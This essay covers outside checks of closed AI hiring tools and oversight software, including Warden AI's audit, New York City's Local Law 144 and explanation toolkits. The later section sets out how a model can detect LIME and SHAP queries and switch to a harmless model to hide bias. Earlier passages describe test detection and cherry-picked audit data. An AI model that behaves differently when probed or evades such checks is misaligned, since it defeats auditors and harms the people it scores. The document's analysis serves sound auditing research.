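# Checking closed AI systems, and the tools that oversee them, from outside

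## What it means to check a closed AI system from outside

Only the owner of a closed, or proprietary, AI system can inspect its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), its code, its training data, and the records of how the owner built and tested it. Many of the systems that rank job applicants, moderate posts or answer questions are closed. So are many oversight tools, the software that companies use to audit, score, filter or monitor AI systems and their output. An audit is a structured check of a system, or of a claim about it, against a stated question or standard. Customers, regulators, researchers and the people these systems score all have reasons to want an audit, but they cannot inspect the systems' internals directly.

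One example is the AI Applicant Reviewer that Endorsed sells to employers. It compares each résumé with hiring criteria that the employer writes in plain English, and gives the candidate a score from 0 to 100. Endorsed hired another company, Warden AI, to audit the scorer for bias every month, and one month's result is public as Warden AI's *Endorsed AI Audit Report* (2025). Warden's software generated the report and its staff reviewed it. The software took in a bulk export of past candidates' names and scores, calculated the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample, and divided that share by the share in the highest-scoring group. Warden grades a ratio of 0.8 or more as "Clear", and every result in the audit received that grade. The ratio was 0.95 for women compared with men, 0.85 for Hispanic candidates compared with Asian candidates, and 0.83 for Hispanic women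 compared with Asian men, which was the lowest in the audit.

An employer deciding whether to buy the scorer can read all of that. It cannot inspect Endorsed's model or Warden's platform, whose methods and datasets Warden describes as proprietary, so it cannot resolve some questions about the published figures. Warden gives the sample as 685,368 people. The rows for women and men add up to exactly that number, but the rows for the four racial groups add up to 961,675. There may be an innocent reason (perhaps the race rows draw on a larger pool), but Warden's report doesn't give one. Warden lists the data as names and scores, and doesn't explain how its platform assigned a sex or a race to each candidate.

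### The system and the oversight tool

Endorsed's scorer and Warden's platform need separate checks, because a fault in one is not evidence of a fault in the other. The mismatch in the race rows is a reason to ask how the platform counts, but it does not suggest that the scorer is biased. Even a platform that worked perfectly would return "Clear" for a biased scorer if the export left out the records that showed the bias, or if the platform did not measure that kind of bias. Warden's ratio, for example, pools candidates for all jobs, so a group could score low for engineering posts and high for sales posts and look fine on average. The ratio also does not measure whether the high scorers are the better candidates.

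To find out whether an oversight tool works, someone has to test the tool itself, for instance on systems with known faults. Buyers get little help with this. The OECD's *Warden AI*, an entry in its public catalogue of AI tools, lists among the bias-auditing platform's benefits that vendors can "win more deals, faster", and carries a notice that the OECD has not vetted the tools in the catalogue. Vendors still cite Warden's verdicts. In *Findem completes independent AI bias audit with Warden AI*, Belisle (2026) announced on behalf of Findem, which sells hiring software, that its applicant matching had met Warden's fairness thresholds. Checking the oversight tool is harder when it is itself an AI model, and Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, ask who audits the auditor.

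### Three questions for any check

Anyone checking a closed AI system or an oversight tool from outside faces three questions: is the claim about it true, is the version tested the same as the one in use, and who chose the evidence?

A claim has to be definite before anyone can find it true or false, and "fair" and "safe" are not definite. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positives, meaning defendants rated high risk who did not reoffend, and found a disparity that disadvantaged Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same rate of reoffending in each racial group. Both sides used the same data but tested different claims, and each could be right about its own. NTIA's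 *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, treats checking whether a system performs "as claimed" as a possible audit in its own right. Such an audit does not settle whether the claim was the right one to make.

An audit can produce a true finding about the wrong system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI systems, describes two ways this happens. In "configuration drift", the model stays the same but the company changes the instructions, filters, tools or routing around it, so the audited behaviour no longer matches what users get. In "portfolio blindness", auditors examine the flagship product while a riskier variant runs elsewhere, perhaps only inside the company. Warden argues for repeating audits because AI systems often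 change monthly, weekly or even daily. The mismatch can also be deliberate. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road because their software detected the test.

The choice of evidence matters just as much. Workday, a large seller of hiring software, asked an outside firm, Secretariat, to analyze one of its candidate-review tools, and published a summary in *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*. The analysis covers Workday's own use of the tool on its own applicants. Job seekers suing the company for discrimination in *Mobley v. Workday* sought the data from its internal bias tests, but a federal magistrate judge in California refused their request on 29 May 2026. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the judge accepted that attorney-client privilege covers the data because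 Workday's lawyers had curated it to give legal advice. A public "AI Fact Sheet" stating that Workday tests for bias did not waive the privilege. The plaintiffs also failed to get the applicant data of Workday's customers, which Workday has no legal right to demand, while some of the third parties they had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. The public can therefore read a summary of the Secretariat analysis but cannot compare it with the internal tests.

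Auditors can face the same limit. BABL AI (2024) audited the ranking feature in Gem's recruiting software and gave its opinion on Gem's statements about its own bias testing and on documents Gem presented. Such an audit can catch a badly run or misreported test, but whether it can catch a test that the company ran and left out depends on what else the auditor may ask to see. Brundage and colleagues reflect this in a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they loosely price at $300,000 to $600,000 an audit, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect cherry-picked results only from the next level up, where auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the audited model is the deployed one.

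### What the auditor can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort audits by the access that the owner grants.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. The auditor can submit the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name to see whether the score changes, but cannot examine the system's components separately. If a chatbot declines a dangerous request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model has learned to decline or a separate filter stopped the answer, and the difference matters if someone later removes the filter. Warden calls its method black-box testing, but it had less than black-box access in the Endorsed audit. It analysed scores that the system had already produced, and the results include no test with Warden's own inputs.

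White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples, but one with access to the activations can use a classifier to check them for any trace of the user's politics. Finding none is stronger evidence than examples alone that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues concede that these techniques are imperfect. An auditor also cannot learn from the weights where the training data came from or what the developer knew about a problem before release.

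For those matters, the auditor needs outside-the-box access, which covers what surrounds the model: code, training data, logs, internal test results and staff. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful material and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. But an auditor cannot tell from these files alone how the finished model will respond to a new input.

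*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, works whatever the model's internal design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if the auditor queries the same configuration that customers use, and configuration drift can make that uncertain. Casper and colleagues add that a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but cannot rule one out. Queries therefore give an audit its most direct evidence but support only limited conclusions on their own. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier systems get only black-box access, though researchers have begun to measure in experiments what deeper access adds.

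### Who appoints, pays and publishes

Audits also differ in how much control the audited company keeps. In an internal audit, the company appoints and pays its own staff to do the work, and decides what to release. These auditors usually have the best access. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the results rarely reach outsiders, who in turn put little trust in such audits.

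In a vendor-commissioned audit, the vendor chooses and pays an outside firm to do the work, and their contract sets what either may publish. The contract makes a large difference. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) contrasts two audits of hiring software. HireVue hired the firm ORCAA, then required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report, which didn't indicate how much HireVue had influenced the wording. The company pymetrics worked with university researchers who published the contract, the audit protocol and the budget. It paid through a research grant to their university before they delivered any results, and it could edit or withhold findings only to protect proprietary information, a category that excluded the findings themselves. Other scholars still objected to an apparent conflict of interest.

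Their objection has some force, because money can influence an auditor even when payment isn't tied to a particular verdict. Warden states that its fees do not depend on the outcome. Brundage and colleagues regard that safeguard as necessary but insufficient, since an auditor who hopes for further work or continued access still has a reason to be lenient. This doesn't show that Warden was lenient, but it does mean that the word "independent", which Warden, Workday and Findem all use for audits that a vendor commissioned, is weaker evidence of impartiality than it seems.

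An audit is independent in the stricter sense when the audited company does not control the auditor's appointment, the payment or the publication of the results. Journalists, academics and advocacy groups work this way, usually with black-box access to a product already on the market, and they may not notice when the vendor changes it. A court can combine independence with deeper access. In 2022, Meta settled a US government case over discriminatory housing advertisements and had to engage a reviewer to verify its compliance reports. Meta could propose a candidate, but the government could ask the court to select someone else, and the settlement listed the information Meta had to hand over. Without a court or a regulator, outsiders mostly get deep access by agreement with the company, and this includes evaluators who work on its premises.

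### Why vendors keep their systems closed

Vendors have serious reasons for secrecy. A model can take years of research and an enormous computing bill to build, and a thief can copy it as a file. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft. Whoever copies the weights gets the product and can run it without the safeguards. Partial disclosure is also risky. Casper and colleagues point out that some internal values that look harmless allow a recipient to reconstruct the weights. An auditor who serves several competitors may also carry know-how from one to another.

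Companies also have privacy and security reasons to withhold information. An auditor studying bias in hiring would like to see real résumés alongside each applicant's race, age and disability, but applicants expect companies to guard such records, and privacy law may forbid sharing them. A precise description of a filter helps people evade it, which is why companies withhold details of how their models might contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

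Vendors of oversight tools can argue that a test loses its value once the company being tested knows the questions. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows a black-box test can correct the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw.

Companies may examine themselves more honestly when they can keep the results secret. BSA, a software industry group, told NTIA that forced publication of internal assessments would "result in less thorough examinations". The Workday ruling protects that candour, since a company can now look hard for bias without creating evidence for its opponents to use against it. The ruling also gives companies a reason to keep tests under their lawyers' control, and Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm's corporate readers, advise them to do so.

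These arguments are strong against publishing everything but weaker against confidential inspection, which is routine in other industries. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They propose similar visits to AI developers, along with restricted interfaces that let auditors run tests on a model without copying it. They add that departing employees, whom competitors actively recruit, may leak more know-how than auditors would. The technical safeguards are less mature than the legal ones. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which the evaluator and the company each kept their material hidden from the other, but it covered only small systems that were not in production. Confidential inspection also leaves the public relying on the inspector's word,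 which makes it more important who appointed the inspector.

### Methods of checking

Outsiders have five main methods, and each is better suited to some of the three questions than to others.

| Method | What the outsider does | Question it helps most with |
|---|---|---|
| Querying | Sends inputs to the system and studies the outputs | Is the claim about the system true? |
| Planted-fault tests | Runs an oversight tool on systems with known flaws | Is the claim about the tool true? |
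| Repeating the vendor's work | Reruns the vendor's tests or recalculates its figures | Is the claim true, and did the vendor select the evidence? |
| Inspection on site | Examines models, records and staff at the company | Who chose the evidence? |
| Cryptographic or hardware proof | Verifies evidence of which model or program ran | Is the thing tested the thing in use? |

Some of these checks take very little work. Adding up the rows of Warden's race table repeats a small part of the vendor's work and requires only the published report, but it reveals a discrepancy that querying Endorsed's scorer would never have revealed.

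## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Warden calculated the ratio for Endorsed using a formula from a New York City rule. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. The law made New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may not use a covered tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Researchers have since collected the audit reports and interviewed auditors, and state officials have examined how the city enforces the law.

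### Which tools the law covers, and who decides

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its final rule of 2023. The phrase applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer who gives a résumé score and an interview equal weight, and never lets the score override the interview, does not need an audit, though another employer using the same software differently might.

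Employers decide for themselves whether a tool's score outweighs their other hiring criteria. The answer depends on how recruiters behave, which applicants cannot observe, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analyzed 46 public comments on the draft rule, some of which they had helped to write. Vendors and hiring platforms called the law too broad and onerous. Civil society groups wanted the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters asked to keep it, and the city did. The vendors' concern about breadth was reasonable, since a law covering every score a recruiter looks at would require audits of tools that barely affect applicants' chances. But the test makes it very hard for outsiders to tell who is breaking the law.

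The employer must get the audit, because most vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. A vendor may still arrange an audit for its customers to use. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The rule disqualifies anyone who helped to build, sell or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. It doesn't stop the vendor from choosing the auditor or supplying the data. In one of the rule's examples, the employer asks the vendor for an audit and the vendor sends the auditor data from several employers. An audit can therefore count as "independent" under the law even if the vendor controls much of the process.

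The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's number of applicants, rate and ratio, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. Applicants who live in the city must get ten business days' notice that the employer uses such a tool, but the employer does not have to offer them an alternative. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

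### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who were selected. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median, as Warden did for Endorsed. The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability.

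The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 may keep using it after publishing the figure. Warden's threshold of 0.8 comes instead from the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that federal agencies use to decide when a difference in selection rates deserves a closer look. The city's example of a valid audit, for a tool that scores "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. (That figure comes from just 12 women, and sampling error alone can move a ratio a long way in a group that small.) Other discrimination laws still apply, so a low published ratio can become evidence against the employer.

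A high impact ratio can also mislead. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men, no woman gets an interview. Employers set different cut-offs for the same tool, and an audit that measures only who scored above the median cannot show the effect of a particular cut-off.

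Publishing the counts as well as the ratios lets outsiders check the arithmetic, and the city's official template for these audits contains an error that such a check reveals. Its table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, for a ratio of 0.97. Its table by race and sex lists 395 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 172, which would make the ratio about 0.84. The second table has only 13 fewer applicants but 32 fewer selections, so applicants whose sex was not recorded cannot explain the difference. The numbers are invented, so the error harmed nobody.

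### Pooled data

Many employers do not have enough applicants of every group for a meaningful calculation, so the rule lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling can hide discrimination completely:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 (women lower) |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 (men lower) |
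| Pooled | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each employer's own figures would suggest a serious problem. Both could publish the pooled ratio of 1.0.

Pooling data from several employers can also create a disparity that none of them has. Suppose one employer selects half of its male and female applicants, and another selects a tenth of each. If the first has 80 male and 20 female applicants and the second has 20 male and 80 female, the pooled figures are 42 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.43, although neither employer treated the sexes differently. A vendor with a poor pooled ratio could therefore fairly say that its tool might not be at fault.

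An employer may rely on pooled data only if it has given the auditor data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum for how much of the pool must come from the employer. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that the employers in a pool don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. If an employer contributes 200 applicants to a pool of 200,000, its own results will barely affect the published ones.

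Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under the law that they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. They also found "silent duplicates", identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling data across employers could explain this and would be legal, but an applicant who reads JetBlue's report may learn very little about hiring at the company.

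Auditors may use test data when employers lack enough real data for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the city has not defined. About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors generated the scores of imaginary applicants with a random-number function, and others used data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate, so these audits seem to reveal little or nothing about the tool.

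### How few employers publish

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were following the law. In the autumn of 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

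Wright and colleagues do not conclude from these numbers that employers are widely disobeying the law. An employer with no report on its website might not use such software, or might have decided that its software is exempt. It might be waiting for an auditor, have sent its notices by email, or have an audit that it has chosen to hide. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The 18 reports give a count of employers who complied, but outsiders cannot calculate what share of the employers covered by the law they represent.

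Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

The few results that employers published looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers hold back bad results, and some evidence supports this. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. People in the audit industry also believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. None of this shows how often employers hold back bad results.

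A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to risk a fine rather than publish an audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year of violations at $547,500. A discrimination suit can cost far more, and neither the city nor any federal agency protects an employer from having its published audit used against it.

In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled a year later, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier finding less than it seems to, because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and needs only one low ratio to count toward the 53%. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. Employers evidently do publish some of their bad results.

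### What auditors receive

To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor needs only a list of outcomes and each person's sex and race, not the model, its code or the ability to send it a test résumé. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool and what evidence to collect beyond the minimum.

Auditors can struggle to get even the minimum data. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other people working under the law between July 2023 and January 2024. Since the law binds the employer but the vendor often holds the data, auditors had to persuade vendors that had no obligation to share it. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party". Others said that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access to data they needed. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary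 systems and applicants' personal details. In many cases auditors addressed that concern by using an interface or database that released only the relevant fields, which suggests that confidentiality justified limiting access rather than refusing it.

The choice of which records to audit can determine the result. The law lets an employer limit an audit to certain regions or periods, though under the city's guidance the audit should explain why. One auditor told the interviewers that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Auditors said they would not do this, and the interviews offer no proof that anyone did. Researchers use the term "fairwashing" for deliberately selecting evidence to make a biased system look fair. A reader who has only the published summary would be unlikely to detect it.

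Most of the audits are missing information about applicants, because many people do not state their sex or race on an application. The city forbids auditors to infer the missing data, but some told Groves and colleagues that auditors still guess race and sex from names. One client with no records of gender had assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the population is.

In the collection that Gerchick and colleagues analyzed, 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they included. The researchers worked out how much this could matter. If *x* applicants have no recorded group, and all of them in fact belonged to the group in question, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

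selected ÷ (applicants + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*)

The city's sample report lists 390 Black applicants, of whom the tool selected 170, and gives an impact ratio of 0.84 compared with white applicants. It also lists 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be between 170 of 640, if the tool rejected all 250, and 420 of 640, if it selected them all. The impact ratio would then be between 0.51 and 1.27.

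When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits that gave the number of missing applicants, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to one group. They acknowledge that this is unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, 28% could have been below 0.8. These figures show how little some of the published ratios can establish, including ratios that vendors have cited as proof of fairness, but they don't estimate how many tools are biased. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of that audit apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group.

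Some auditors said in interviews that a client's first question was whether the audit was worth the money. The required audits were a small part of some firms' business, and these firms earned more from advising the same clients on data management and other AI laws. Some interviewees thought this advice improved the audits, because a client with orderly records is easier to audit. Others refused to combine the two roles, and pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

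### Two audits from before the law

The audits that pymetrics and HireVue commissioned before the law took effect went further into the software than the city now requires.

The company pymetrics had job applicants play short computer games and used the results to predict who would do well. It claimed to test every model against the four-fifths rule before an employer could use it. Researchers at Northeastern University inspected the source code to check whether the software really ran that test, and concluded that it did. They and the company described the work in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson and colleagues, 2021). A table of impact ratios could not have supported that conclusion, because good ratios might come from luck or from a favourable selection of data. The contract let the researchers see the code and publish their findings. The audit did not cover whether the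 games identified good workers. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, which adds to the concerns about independence that other scholars had already raised over the audit's funding.

In January 2021 HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, announced the results of an audit by the consulting firm ORCAA and presented them as support for the fairness of its assessments. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who had read the report, objected that ORCAA had examined one particular use of the software and not the facial analysis that critics had attacked the company for. HireVue required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report, so most people who saw the announcement had to rely on the company's account of what the auditor had found.

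Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their bias audit results where anyone can read them, which is an improvement on HireVue's terms. But it doesn't require anyone to inspect the code the way the Northeastern team did, and an applicant who sees a good ratio cannot find out what produced it.

### How the city enforces the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, the Comptroller judged the system "ineffective". The city had relied on complaints from the public. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached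 the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help. Timko and Schmidt have a commercial interest because they write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and conducted all of the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found silent duplicates.

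The choice of companies matters as much as the gap between one and 17. All 32 came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. The review therefore covered only employers who had at least tried to comply, and it provided no evidence about the much larger number who had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check audits more thoroughly, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software in its investigations. Demonstrations could help with the question of scope, since an investigator who watches a recruiter use a tool can see how much weight the recruiter gives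 the score. But the department declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations nobody had reported, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

The department may have taken a tougher approach since. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, warns businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement under Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission and became commissioner early that year. It says the department has more money and staff, though its responsibilities extend well beyond hiring software. Extra staff would make it easier to check the audits that employers publish. To learn whether employers who publish nothing are exempt, the department would also have to ask them how they use their software rather than wait for complaints, because applicants may not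 know that the software exists.

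## Commercial governance toolkits and content-moderation services

Governments, international bodies and companies offer governance toolkits, which are questionnaires, frameworks and programs for scoring or documenting almost any AI system. Other companies sell moderation services, which score posts and chatbot messages for hate speech, threats and other harmful content. Outsiders can test a moderation service by sending it text and reading the scores. Toolkits are harder to check because their results usually depend on answers and data that only the company using them holds.

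### How a toolkit produces a score

The government of Dubai publishes one of the simpler toolkits. Kaye and Dixon (2023) describe it in *Risky Analysis*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. The user first answers questions to establish whether an AI system makes insignificant, significant or critical decisions. The user then answers yes or no to statements about the system, for example that the organisation has taken steps to treat people in the same circumstances equally. The tool uses these answers, which nobody audits, to calculate scores for fairness, accountability and transparency and to suggest improvements.

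Anyone can enter the same answers and get the same scores, but that checks only the arithmetic. If a company answers yes when it should answer no, a discriminatory system gets a good fairness score. A buyer with some bargaining power can ask to see the evidence behind each answer, but someone whose loan application the system rejected usually can't.

Other toolkits measure the system itself rather than collect answers about it. A company using Singapore's AI Verify supplies its model and test data, and the software calculates fairness metrics and how much each input affects the model's predictions. A buyer who has the same model and data can repeat the calculation. An outsider without them can at most read the code, which may reveal a bad method but not badly chosen test data.

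*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 audit tools and draws on interviews with 35 people who build or use them. Nearly half of the tools help set standards, and many of those are checklists or statements of principle. About three in ten measure a system's performance. Only about a dozen give auditors controlled access to a company's models or data, and for-profit companies built three-quarters of those. The catalogue relies on English-language searches and publicly listed tools, so it probably misses many proprietary products. Still, 78% of the listed tools are free and open source, which suggests that outside auditors lack data more than they lack methods.

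In interviews, one auditor at a civil society group said companies usually let in only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Auditors also reported needing details such as how a company had sampled its data or which model version the data came from, but companies often disclosed only part of this information. One journalist preferred to analyse outputs from outside, and said "inside access can actually be a trap" because it gives such a limited view.

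### The measures inside the toolkits

Kaye and Dixon reviewed more than 30 toolkits and related documents, mainly from governments and international bodies, to examine what the toolkits calculate or recommend. They found that 18 met their definition of an AI governance tool. Seven of the 18 (39%) mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers have criticised: the four-fifths rule and two methods for explaining a model's predictions, SHAP and LIME.

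| Publisher and toolkit | Criticised measures |
|---|---|
| Chile's public procurement agency, standard terms for buying AI | LIME |
| Inter-American Development Bank, data science handbook | Shapley values, on which SHAP is based |
| NITI Aayog (India), principles for responsible AI | SHAP and LIME |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore, Veritas | SHAP, LIME, and software that uses the four-fifths rule |
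| Singapore's media development authority, AI Verify | SHAP, and software that uses the four-fifths rule |
| US Government Accountability Office, AI accountability framework | Software that uses the four-fifths rule |
| OECD, catalogue of AI tools | 15 entries with one or more of these measures |

The 39% is weaker evidence of faulty toolkits than it seems. The sample is small, and Kaye and Dixon did not draw it at random. They also counted any mention of a criticized method or of software that includes one. The US Government Accountability Office only named AI Fairness 360, a free software package, as an example of guidance an agency might consider, and the criticism applies to only one of the package's methods. The Monetary Authority of Singapore warned that SHAP and LIME might themselves introduce bias. The criticism of SHAP matters more for AI Verify, because its software runs SHAP. The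 review also contains little about commercial platforms, though Kaye and Dixon found that some companies selling AI software were still citing the four-fifths rule in August 2023.

The problem with the 80% rule is mostly where people apply it. Programmers have built its threshold into general fairness software that people use outside hiring and outside the United States. If a bank approves 99% of applicants from one group and 80% from another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.81, which passes, although the bank rejects the second group 20 times as often. Even in hiring, the chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission warned employers in June 2023 against relying on the rule alone.

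### How a model can fool an explanation

An auditor looking for bias wants to know which facts about a person drove a model's decision. LIME and SHAP estimate this with only black-box access. They take one person's record, make many altered copies of it, submit the copies to the model and record its answers. They then look for a simple formula that gives each feature, such as age or income, a weight, and that comes as close as possible to the model's answers:

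minimise Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the model, *g* is the simple formula and *x′* is an altered copy. The factor π sets how much each copy counts, and Ω is a penalty for complicated formulas. LIME makes its copies by adding random noise and gives more weight to copies close to the original. SHAP replaces some of the features with typical values and weights the copies using a result from game theory, so that the features' contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. If race has a large weight in *g*, the model probably relies on it.

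LIME and SHAP can both mislead an honest user. Kaye and Dixon point out that LIME uses randomly altered copies of a case, so a second run on the same case can give a different explanation. They also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP could not accurately describe what its values meant.

A dishonest vendor can exploit the methods deliberately. The altered copies often look unlike real records, since random noise can give a defendant 2.7 previous convictions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a detector to recognise such copies and used it to switch between two models:

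- if the record looks real, use the biased model;
- if the record looks like an altered copy, use a harmless model.

The biased model decided by race alone in two datasets, one of defendants scored by COMPAS and one of crime rates in US communities. In a third dataset, of German loan applicants, it decided by sex alone. The harmless model used a decoy feature unrelated to race in the two crime datasets, and the size of repayments relative to income in the loan dataset. LIME ranked the decoy first for every test case in the crime datasets, and ranked the repayment feature first for 91% of the loan applicants. With SHAP, the trick worked in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. SHAP did better when the harmless model used two decoys, but it still did not rank race first in about 70% of cases.

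Models built to fool LIME made the same decisions about real people as the original biased model in every test case, but those built to fool SHAP matched it in only 75% to 91% of cases. Models built to fool LIME also failed to fool SHAP, so an auditor who runs both has a better chance of noticing the deception. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment for *SHLIME* and got nearly the same results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, and the combined score held up better as the detector improved. They tested it only against attacks designed for LIME or SHAP separately, and an attacker who knew about the combined score might design a better attack.

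Slack and colleagues built these models for an experiment and did not find a vendor using the trick. An auditor can also get around it by looking at decisions about real people, since the bias has no effect unless the model applies it to them. The COMPAS model whose bias was hidden from LIME labelled every Black defendant high risk and nobody else, so a simple comparison of rates would have exposed it. New York's impact ratio has many faults, but this trick would not distort it if the auditor received complete records. An auditor who uses LIME or SHAP to argue that a model ignores race should therefore also publish the outcomes for each group.

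### Outside assurance and certificates

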